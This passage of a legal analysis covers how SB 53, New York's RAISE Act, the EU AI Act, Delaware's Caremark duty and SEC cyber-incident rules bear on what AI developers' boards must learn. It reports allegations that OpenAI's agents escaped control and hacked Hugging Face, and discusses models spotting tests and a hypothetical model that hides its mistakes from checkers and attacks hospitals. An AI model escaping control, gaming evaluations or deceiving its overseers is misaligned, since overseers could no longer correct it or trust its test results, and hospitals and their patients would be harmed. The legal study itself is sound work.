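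A watchdog has accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law in its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a claim OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A watchdog cannot collect the penalty for a violation.

### The staff complaints that directors must see

The rule about directors is in a separate part of SB 53, which added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the section as it stood on 1 January 2026. Large developers must give certain employees a reasonable way to make anonymous disclosures inside the company. The company must share these disclosures, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

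The channel is meant for "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of the law, but that only covered employees can use it to report catastrophic risks. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a catastrophic risk but no violation may therefore have no right to use it.

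A company that shared only statistics about complaints would probably break the law, which refers to the disclosures themselves. But the law does not specify a format or who prepares the material, so managers could presumably send a summary that makes an alarming complaint sound mild. Sharing the company's responses as well helps directors see whether anybody took the complaint seriously.

The law most naturally means that every director should receive the material, because it refers to "officers and directors" and makes an exception only for people accused of wrongdoing. It doesn't say "all" directors, so a company might send the material only to a board committee, but it would be relying on a less natural reading.

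A complaint made just after one quarterly report could wait about three months for the next, which is a long time in AI development. The law provides no faster route to the board for urgent complaints. The employee who complained must receive an update on the investigation every month, so they may hear about it more often than the directors do. Anthropic's policy goes further than the law by promising prompt updates on serious confirmed complaints.

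Under the exception, the company does not have to share an employee's complaint with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. For example, if a safety researcher at a large developer reports that the chief executive hid a test result, the company must still send the complaint to the other officers and directors, who can investigate without the chief executive watching.

But the exception only removes a duty to share, so anyone may still show the complaint to the chief executive, and the other officers who receive it probably report to him or her. It is also unclear whether an accused director loses the right to see only that complaint or all of that quarter's complaints. If an employee accused the whole board, the company would not have to show the complaint to any director. Such an accusation is quite possible, because directors who approved a dangerous release would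 have done so as a board.

SB 53 also bans retaliation, because employees who fear for their jobs will not use even a well-designed channel. If a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This demanding standard probably does more to get bad news to directors than the quarterly deadline does.

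The quarterly rule is weakly enforced. The $1 million penalty doesn't apply to it, because that penalty covers violations of SB 53's rules in the Business and Professions Code and the quarterly rule is in the Labor Code. A covered employee can ask a court to order the company to comply, and the court can make the company pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees. However, the employee may never find out that the directors were not told. The monthly updates must describe the investigation and the company's actions, but they need not mention the board.

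The rule also doesn't cover every warning from staff. An email to executives, like the one two OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face attack, is not clearly a disclosure through the anonymous channel, so the company might have no duty under this rule to pass it on to directors. The rule also doesn't require the company to tell directors about a dangerous test result if nobody complains about it.

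SB 53 does not require directors who receive a complaint to act on it. However, they may struggle to deny later that they knew, which matters for a red-flag claim.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without enough safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about both. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the filing, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

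The state sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, according to the complaint's title page, rather than under SB 53. It seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum, although the total depends on how many violations the court counts. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

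SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and California's courts allow a plaintiff to prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it broke another statute. Two of the complaint's allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it failed to follow its own internal policies, resemble conduct that SB 53 penalises. But SB 53 covers only misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, and only breaches of the framework itself, so the state would have an easier case under older, broader laws. Public nuisance law, for example, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares and requires no minimum number of deaths.

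The suit does not depend on what OpenAI's directors knew. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that California plaintiffs routinely use so that they can add people later. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Whether directors ignored such signs or missed them could decide whether they were liable under Delaware law, but the distinction matters much less in this suit because the state is suing the companies.

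OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Boone also quotes its spokesperson as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. In its complaint, which no court has yet ruled on, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

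If California wins or settles, the outcome could affect OpenAI's board, as Boeing's first settlement affected Boeing's. The state has asked for orders that would change OpenAI's business practices, and these could easily include a requirement to report serious incidents to the board.

Four private advocacy groups are trying a similar approach. Days earlier, they had prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can collect.

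### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to the California law. Legislators passed the amendments in 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report each safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

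The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's quarterly rule because it does not require an internal channel for complaints. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to New York may still help directors indirectly, since a chief executive who has to notify the state that quickly would be unwise to let the board learn of the incident from the press. But the company can file the report without any director having seen it, and the 72 hours never start if the company never determines that an incident has happened.

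Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and dollar thresholds as California's law. The law firm Akerman estimates it applies to perhaps a dozen companies.

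### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

No federal measure appears to have overridden these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Only a federal law, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling could stop California from enforcing SB 53.

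A bipartisan draft bill in the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

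SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. It also lets California accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Whether the quarterly rule survived a broader federal override would depend on the bill's wording, because the rule is part of an AI safety law but is also a labour law that protects whistleblowers. Congress might override California's rules on safety frameworks and leave its employment rules in place, or it might override both.

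### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (large-scale harm that could spread across the EU) if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. None of these duties requires the company to inform its directors.

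The duty to report incidents also has a gap. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. The paper considers only serious harm to property or the environment plausible in the Hugging Face case. A model caught deceiving its developer before any harm is done fits the definition even less well.

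The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses directors more directly. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The chapter refers to the "management body" because European countries organise company leadership in different ways. In a US company, the management body in its supervisory function is roughly the board of directors, and in its executive function it is the senior executives.

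Companies that sign this chapter promise to make somebody responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, must oversee how the company manages that risk. A company can meet this commitment by assigning oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. The overseers should also receive internal and, where appropriate, external assurance that the company's processes for managing the risk are adequate. The management body must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money and computing power.

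A company that followed the Code could not repeat Boeing's original mistake of giving no committee responsibility for its most important danger. Under the Code, the overseers should also be told whether the whole system works, whereas directors under SB 53 receive only the complaints that staff happen to make. But the Code does not specify how often the overseers must be told, or which test results or incidents must be reported to them. The overseers can also be an independent body other than the board, so a company could follow the Code without giving its board the main role.

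By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act, but it has to persuade the Commission that it complies by other means, which might not include a board committee.

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California asking it to treat any developer that signed a parallel framework, such as the European Code, as complying with the state's requirements. The law does not go that far. It lets a federal standard replace its rules on incident reports, but signing the Code does not excuse a developer from telling its directors about staff complaints.

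The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, which is enough to get a board's attention even without a rule on board reporting. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

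The table compares what the laws in California, New York and the EU require for boards.

| Law | What must reach the board | How soon | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, staff complaints | Disclosures made through the internal channel, and the company's responses, except to anyone accused | At least once a quarter | No fine in SB 53; court orders and legal fees |
| SB 53, rules for developers | Nothing, unless the company's own framework promises it | As the framework provides | Up to $1 million per violation |
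| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nothing; incident reports go to the state within 72 hours | No deadline for telling the board | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Nothing expressly; serious incidents go to the AI Office | No deadline for telling the board | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Assurance that the company manages systemic risk adequately, which can go to another independent body instead | No fixed interval | No fine of its own; the AI Act's fines apply if the company breaks the Act |

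## Does the Caremark duty reach dangerous capabilities and alignment failures?

California, New York and the EU require little reporting to boards, but their AI laws may still change what directors have to find out, because Delaware's judges are much harder on a company that breaks the law than on one whose lawful risk turns out badly. The Caremark duty clearly covers breaches of binding statutes and regulations, but judges have never settled whether it also covers business risk. A developer can often build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

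Little legal authority directly addresses AI. In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk. In June, lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there was still no final decision on failures of AI governance. The nearest precedents concern mortgages, hotel bookings and network software.

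### Breaking the law and losing money

In the financial crisis of 2008, Citigroup lost heavily on investments backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Its shareholders brought a Caremark claim, arguing that the directors had failed to monitor the risk. They said the board had ignored red flags, including a housing market in decline since 2005, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcy of several lenders. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. The judge, William Chandler, saw signs of a worsening market but none of misconduct at Citigroup, and the board committee responsible for risk had met 23 times in two years.

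Chandler worried mainly about hindsight. Banks earn money by taking risks, and after a huge loss a judge can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the odds or were just unlucky. If judges held directors liable for failed bets, boards would avoid bets worth making. This reasoning works best when the losers are shareholders, who, unlike people harmed by an AI model, accepted the risk in return for a share of the profit. But the financial crisis also hurt millions of people who had never owned a Citigroup share, and that made no difference to the ruling.

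Chandler accepted that a shareholder might win such a claim "under some set of facts". *In re Citigroup* (2009), a note by Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that defends directors, said the ruling both created a duty to oversee business performance and all but ended it. The firm was right that such a claim would be extremely hard to win. It was on weaker ground in saying the ruling created the duty, since later judges have said it is still an open question whether the duty exists.

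Goldman Sachs's shareholders argued in 2011 that the bank's pay scheme had encouraged unethical trading, such as selling clients mortgage-linked investments that the bank was betting would fail. Judge Sam Glasscock answered in a Delaware court opinion that most of this conduct was lawful and that "legal, if risky" actions do not put a board on notice of unlawful ones. A safety researcher's memo calling a planned release reckless would face the same objection, unless the researcher could name a law the release would break.

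### Two companies that were hacked

Cyber risk resembles model risk more closely than mortgages do. It is technical, it changes quickly, and directors depend on specialists to explain it.

Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and later found that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system, putting the data of hundreds of millions of people at risk. In February 2017 Marriott's directors had heard that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards. Managers promised to act at once but did not update the board for a year. Judge Lori Will dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2021.

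Will reasoned that the card industry's standards were not law, because financial institutions impose them by contract. Marriott may well have broken an actual law as well, since Britain's data protection regulator fined it £18.4 million in 2020 over the attack. But this did not help the shareholders either, because nothing suggested that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation. Will's opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, distinguishes "a flawed effort" from "a deliberate failure to act", and only the latter breaches the duty. But she wrote that as the law on cybersecurity develops, "corporate governance must evolve" with it. On that view, a new safety statute can add to what a board has to monitor, even if it never mentions directors.

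The closest precedent for an AI developer is the SolarWinds case. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, affecting up to 18,000 customers. SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40 percent of their value. The shareholders alleged that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019. In the 26 months between the company going public and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. One committee was briefed on it in February 2019, but the follow-up planned for January 2020 never took place.

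Glasscock, who had decided the Goldman case, called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers, but he dismissed the shareholders' suit against SolarWinds's directors in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022). The shareholders had cited guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the New York Stock Exchange. But the SEC's guidance dealt with what companies tell investors, and the exchange's guide was not binding. SolarWinds also had two working committees in charge of cyber risk, which was enough to count as a reporting system, though a "subpar" one. Nobody had told the directors about the password. Glasscock thought the committees' work looked far from ideal in hindsight, but he saw carelessness rather than bad faith.

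Shortly after the attack, SolarWinds set up a new board committee for technology and cybersecurity. The shareholders argued that this was an admission that the old arrangements had failed, but Glasscock rejected that argument. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision for the reasons he had given. An AI developer can therefore improve its board's oversight after an accident without admitting that its earlier oversight failed.

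Because the shareholders had failed to show bad faith, Glasscock did not have to decide whether the Caremark duty covers business risk. He also doubted that a crime by outsiders has a close enough connection to the board for directors to be liable. Will had made a similar point about Marriott, which she described as "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator".

By this reasoning, the Caremark duty may reach alignment failures more easily than it reaches the misuse of dangerous capabilities. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer can compare itself to SolarWinds, whose software criminals turned against its customers. If the model attacks the hospital when nobody asked it to, there is no outside criminal to blame, and the developer looks more like Boeing, whose own product killed people. The attack on Hugging Face was an example of the second kind,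 since OpenAI's own models did the hacking. The comparison with SolarWinds would be weaker, though, for a developer that had tested a model, found that it could help criminals and released it without safeguards.

### The case that the duty covers model risk

A company that sells only access to AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on safe ice cream. If cybersecurity is mission critical for a software company, the model's behaviour should also be mission critical for its developer. The original Caremark opinion, which predates the sharp line between law and business, also supports a broad duty. William Allen wrote in it that directors need information about "both the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance", a passage that Glasscock quoted in the Goldman case.

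The most detailed argument for applying the Caremark duty to AI is Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that improve themselves with little human review. A company developing such a system might switch off its activity logs to make it run faster, or let a model deploy its own code changes. According to the post, these are deliberate choices to make the system ungovernable, which would help a shareholder show bad faith. The argument works best if directors knew about the choices, and by the post's own account its strongest example is a board that goes ahead after hearing that a design will make the system impossible to monitor.

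The post also argues that SB 53 supplies the legal requirement that the SolarWinds shareholders lacked. Large developers must now follow their own frameworks, so overseeing model risk is partly a matter of obeying the law. The post contrasts a board whose lawyers never told it about SB 53 with a board whose lawyers did and were ignored, and concludes that "only the second has a bad faith problem". It advises company lawyers to describe the safety of self-improving AI to directors as a legal obligation rather than a business risk. That is good advice for a lawyer who wants directors to take the subject seriously, but the description becomes evidence against directors who don't, so some lawyers may prefer a vaguer one.

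Developers' own publications strengthen the argument that the duty covers these risks. A director of a company that regularly reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic does, can hardly claim to have thought model risk was a minor technical matter. But such a company also has a process for writing the reports, and if the reports go to the board, they are good evidence that the directors were trying to oversee the risk.

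Jeffrey Saviano and colleagues go further in Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock said he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable over business risk alone, but he was imagining directors who behaved in extreme bad faith. The Harvard post misreads this passage when it suggests that AI could be that hypothetical because some of its dangers are so extreme. An enormous danger does not show that the directors overseeing it are dishonest. The post also lists SolarWinds as an example of a mission-critical risk that requires closer oversight even without a binding law, but Glasscock declined to decide whether such risks require it.

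### The case that it does not

SB 53 does not stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. A developer could comply with it fully and still release a model that deceives its users. Shareholders who sued over the release would have the same difficulty as Goldman's shareholders did.

Directors are also harder to hold liable because safety tests are uncertain. A model may fail because the test is badly designed, or pass because it detected that it was being tested. When experts disagree about such results, a board that listens to them and then chooses between their views is making the kind of judgment that Chandler refused to second-guess, so directors are least likely to be held liable for mistakes on the hardest questions.

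Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI doesn't change the Caremark standard, only how directors prove that they acted in good faith. Directors, he writes, "cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes". He is writing mainly about companies that use AI to watch for fraud or other breaches, but the point also applies to companies that build AI.

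A shareholder would benefit from Matera's suggestion that evidence of a fault in the monitoring is itself a red flag, even if the monitoring has found nothing wrong. If directors learn that their company's models can recognise tests, they have less reason to trust good results, and a board that kept accepting those results without question might look as if it preferred not to know. A board that asked for better tests would probably be safe even if the new tests also failed, because the second Boeing ruling protects genuine efforts that don't work.

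The arguments against coverage are much stronger for red-flag claims, where shareholders must show that directors knew what was wrong, than for reporting-system claims. If a large developer's board had no way of hearing about model risk, it would be neglecting both the company's main product and its main safety statute, and a Delaware judge would very probably let a reporting-system claim go ahead.

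### Running a company unlawfully for profit

Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, a principle the pension funds tried to use against Boeing's board. It is best known from litigation over the coal company Massey Energy. The law firm Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* recounts that an explosion at one of Massey's mines killed 29 workers in April 2010. Shareholders blamed directors and officers for failing to monitor mine safety. Judge Leo Strine wrote in 2011 that a director cannot be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

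Judges often quote the principle from the Massey case, but the company's directors never had to answer those allegations at trial. Strine was deciding whether to stop the company's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. He thought there was "little doubt" that the claims would survive a motion to dismiss, but he allowed the sale, after which Massey's former shareholders no longer owned the company on whose behalf they were suing. The Delaware Court of Chancery ended the derivative claims for that reason in 2017, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*.

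Before 2026, releasing a model in breach of a published safety framework probably did not fall under this principle. A framework was a voluntary promise, much like the card industry's standards in the Marriott case, and breaking it might have been foolish or dishonest but was not unlawful in itself. Since SB 53 took effect, a large developer that breaks the framework required by the law also breaks the law. If its directors know this and approve the release to keep up with a competitor, they are knowingly seeking profit through a violation.

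Under the Massey principle, directors may not knowingly break the law, even if the profit would exceed the penalty. A board therefore cannot treat SB 53's fine as a fee for launching a model early, even though the maximum is trivial beside the revenue from a new model. Directors could personally face a greater threat from Delaware law than from California law, because California's penalty falls on the company.

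But it may be hard to show that a developer broke its framework. Developers write their own, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards was kept. Directors who honestly believed that a release complied would have a good defense to a Massey claim. The Marriott opinion cites an earlier case that the court distinguished from Massey because the board had thought throughout that its conduct was lawful.

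A board can also change the framework. Directors who foresee a breach could apparently relax the rule, release the model and publish the explanation afterwards, within the 30 days SB 53 allows. They would still have to avoid misleading the public in the meantime. The written reasons might embarrass them later, but they would be defending a business decision rather than a breach of the law.

Breaking a promise made outside the statutory framework would fall under the principle only if it also broke some other law, such as a ban on misleading statements.

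### The suits over training data

Shareholders have begun to use the Massey principle against companies that build AI, though over copyright and privacy rather than safety. In August 2026 an Apple shareholder sued the company's directors and executives over what the complaint calls an unlawful business strategy of knowingly using copyrighted works to develop its AI services, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Apple is incorporated in California, so the case may do little to clarify Delaware law.

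In November a shareholder, Phil Rosen, brought a similar derivative suit over Alphabet, Google's parent company. He accuses the board of ignoring red flags that Google was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The complaint names 13 directors and officers, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Both suits are in federal court in California, and the allegations are unproven.

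These claims are easier to plead than a claim about a dangerous model because the shareholder can name the laws. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that Rosen alleges both copyright infringement and violations of an Illinois statute that requires companies to get a written release before collecting people's voiceprints. He says Google took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without these releases.

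Rosen can also argue from public documents that the directors knew. Copyright holders and others have been suing Google over AI training since July 2023, and a board would struggle to claim it was unaware of those cases. By contrast, a shareholder complaining about a failed safety test would have to find out that the test existed, then show that the result had reached the directors.

The financial harm is also easier to show. Rosen cites a $100 million settlement that Google paid in an earlier privacy case and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A derivative suit seeks to recover the company's losses, but a model that deceives its testers may cost its developer nothing until something goes badly wrong.

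Rosen could still lose. A lawsuit against Google doesn't prove that it broke the law, and its directors may have believed that training on copyrighted works was legal, as AI developers generally argue. His allegation that Google used pirated collections of books and images is more promising, because it is harder to believe in good faith that piracy is lawful. He has asked for changes in how Alphabet is governed, including effective oversight of compliance with copyright and voiceprint laws. If he got them, Alphabet's directors might learn a lot about where training data comes from without learning anything more about what the models can do.

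### One accident, four boards

Suppose a Delaware company called Tern sells access to a single AI model. Tern is a large developer under SB 53, and its charter protects directors from liability for carelessness. Its model escapes from a customer's system and shuts down the computers of several hospitals without anyone asking it to. Tern pays heavy compensation, loses half its value and faces a derivative suit against its directors. Whether the suit survives a motion to dismiss depends on what the board knew and did before the incident.

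If the board had never received any test results, the shareholder would bring a reporting-system claim and compare Tern to Blue Bell. The directors would compare Tern to SolarWinds, where one briefing in 26 months was enough. That defense might work if they had made a committee responsible for model safety and the committee had met and discussed it. Without a committee, they might point to the staff complaints they received each quarter under SB 53, but those would be a poor substitute for test results. Tern's directors would probably lose the motion, because they would have made no effort of their own to learn whether their only product was safe.

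Now suppose Tern's board received a safety report every quarter, but managers left out the tests the model had failed. The directors would very likely win, because they had a reporting system and relied on it honestly. Delaware's courts do not assume that directors knew about a problem just because somebody was supposed to tell them. Blue Bell's board never asked for food-safety reports, whereas Tern's asked for test results and received misleading reports. The managers who hid the failures could be sued as officers, although the board would normally decide whether to sue.

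The directors' position would change if they had reason to doubt the reports, for example because an outside evaluator had written publicly that Tern's results looked incomplete, or an employee had complained that managers were removing failures. A board that heard either warning and asked no questions would be acting rather like Boeing's directors after the Lion Air crash.

The shareholder would have a much stronger case if the board had knowingly broken Tern's framework. Suppose the framework promised an outside test of every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A competitor was about to launch, and the directors released a model without the test even though Tern's lawyer had warned them that skipping it would violate SB 53. The Massey principle would apply, and the charter clause would not protect the directors.

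The lawyer's warning would be crucial evidence. According to a Delaware court order, the shareholder in a recent suit over Regions Bank could quote a regulator's order, which said the bank had delayed ending certain overdraft fees even though its compliance staff had advised that ending them sooner was less risky. Tern's shareholder would also have to connect the violation to the accident. That would be fairly easy if the violation were a missing cyberattack test, but very hard if it were only the late publication of a document.

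In the last version of the Tern example, researchers told the directors that the model often hid its mistakes from the people checking its work. No law addressed this alignment failure. It did not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and the framework did not mention it. If the directors discussed it, asked what could be done and decided to go ahead, a court would almost certainly treat the release as a business judgment, even though it ended in disaster.

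If Tern's directors heard the warning and did nothing, the shareholder would have a better argument. Under the second Boeing ruling, a red flag can point to serious harm as well as to lawbreaking, but it must concern the kind of misconduct that later caused the damage. The directors would say that a model that hides its mistakes is very different from a model that attacks hospitals. AI safety researchers might see an obvious connection, since both involve a model escaping human control, but a judge who called years of warnings about Capital One's compliance "yellow flags" might not. The red flag that counted at Boeing was a fatal crash, so a worrying test result before anyone has been hurt would probably not be enough.

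Tern's directors would therefore be in more legal danger for skipping a promised test than for knowingly releasing a deceptive model. This strange result follows because the duty depends so heavily on what other laws forbid. Legislators could change it by requiring developers to fix serious alignment failures before release. California's suit against OpenAI might change it without a new statute. If courts decide that running poorly monitored AI agents is a public nuisance or an unfair business practice, directors who knowingly allow it will have more trouble calling that a business risk.

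## When must a model failure be reported as a cyber incident?

A listed US company has four business days to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material. No federal rule sets a similar deadline for telling investors about model failures, so when a model fails, a listed developer has to work out whether the failure was also a cyber incident. The deadline matters to directors because the company can meet it only if news of an incident quickly reaches someone senior enough to judge whether it is material.

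The SEC (2023) set the deadline because it believed companies were under-reporting cyberattacks. The deadline is in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The same rules created Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they and their boards oversee cyber risk.

### Which developers have to report

The rules bind companies that file regular reports with the SEC, usually because their shares trade on a US exchange. The SEC counted 1,174 foreign companies and about 7,300 that file on its domestic forms, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The foreign companies have a lighter duty, because they need to report to the SEC only the material incidents that they disclose elsewhere, for example to a foreign stock exchange.

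Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies in October 2025 and therefore outside the rules. Companies of that size used to have to register with the SEC once they had 500 shareholders on their books. In 2012 Congress raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A fund that pools many people's money can also count as one shareholder.

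Private developers must obey the ban on securities fraud, but they have no duty to file a Form 8-K. A company that sells shares to the public becomes subject to the reporting rules on the day its registration statement takes effect. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement in November 2026.

### What counts as an incident

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or conducted through the company's information systems. The incident must jeopardise "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information on them, which means it puts the company at risk of having its secrets read, its data or software altered, or its systems made unavailable.

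The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events, which generally include accidents, so no human hacker is required. The SEC's example was a company that exposes customers' data by mistake. An AI agent's unintended action fairly easily counts as an accident in this sense.

"Information systems" include those a company uses as well as those it owns. Businesses had asked the SEC to leave out systems they do not control, but the SEC refused because a company could then escape the rules by renting all its computing.

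The word "jeopardises" means that an event can be an incident before it causes any damage. Businesses objected to this too, and the SEC replied that companies only have to report material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It declined to set a dollar threshold because an incident can badly damage a company's reputation or customer relationships in ways that are hard to measure in money. Likely lawsuits and investigations also count towards materiality.

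Materiality depends on how an incident affects the company, so two companies can suffer the same incident and only one may have to report it. A model failure that had a major effect on a company that sells only AI might be minor for Alphabet, which also has a huge advertising business.

### The four business days

The four days start when the company determines that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. To stop companies from putting off that decision, the rules require them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording after businesses complained that it would push them into hasty conclusions.

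The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. If a board committee makes the finding, the company may not postpone the committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. The company also may not change its procedures during an incident to give itself more time or to raise the threshold for telling managers. It may not wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to make the finding, which the SEC thought likely when an attack reached a company's "crown jewels". Following its normal procedures gives a company good evidence that it acted in good faith.

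The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on the company. It need not include technical details that would hinder the response. If the company does not yet know something the form requires, it must amend the filing later.

An AI developer can postpone a filing only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can allow a delay of up to 30 days, then up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can allow a final delay of up to 60 days, but only if the risk is to national security. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

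Item 1.05 of Form 8-K does not require directors to take part in deciding whether an incident is material or in disclosing it. A company can leave the decision to its executives, and its board could in theory learn of a material incident from the public filing.

Item 106 requires a company to describe each year how its board oversees cyber threats, name any committee responsible, and explain how the directors learn about these risks. The SEC dropped plans to make companies disclose how often directors discuss cyber threats and whether any director is an expert in them. It accepted that directors with broad experience of risk often supervise technical matters well without special expertise.

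The SEC also said its aim was to inform investors, not to influence how companies manage cyber risk. A company whose directors never hear about cyber risks therefore complies with Item 106 as long as it describes this truthfully. Few companies would want to publish such a description, and a Delaware board that did so would come close to admitting a claim that it had failed to set up a reporting system. But Item 106 covers only threats to a company's own systems and information. A developer could fully describe how its board learns about cyber risks without disclosing how, or whether, the board learns the results of tests of whether its models could help make biological weapons.

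### Testing the definition on model failures

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, clearly counts as an incident. Copying the weights breaches the confidentiality of information on the developer's systems, even if the developer keeps its own copy and its products still work. This is true whether the thief is a foreign spy or an employee, and whether the developer owns or rents the server.

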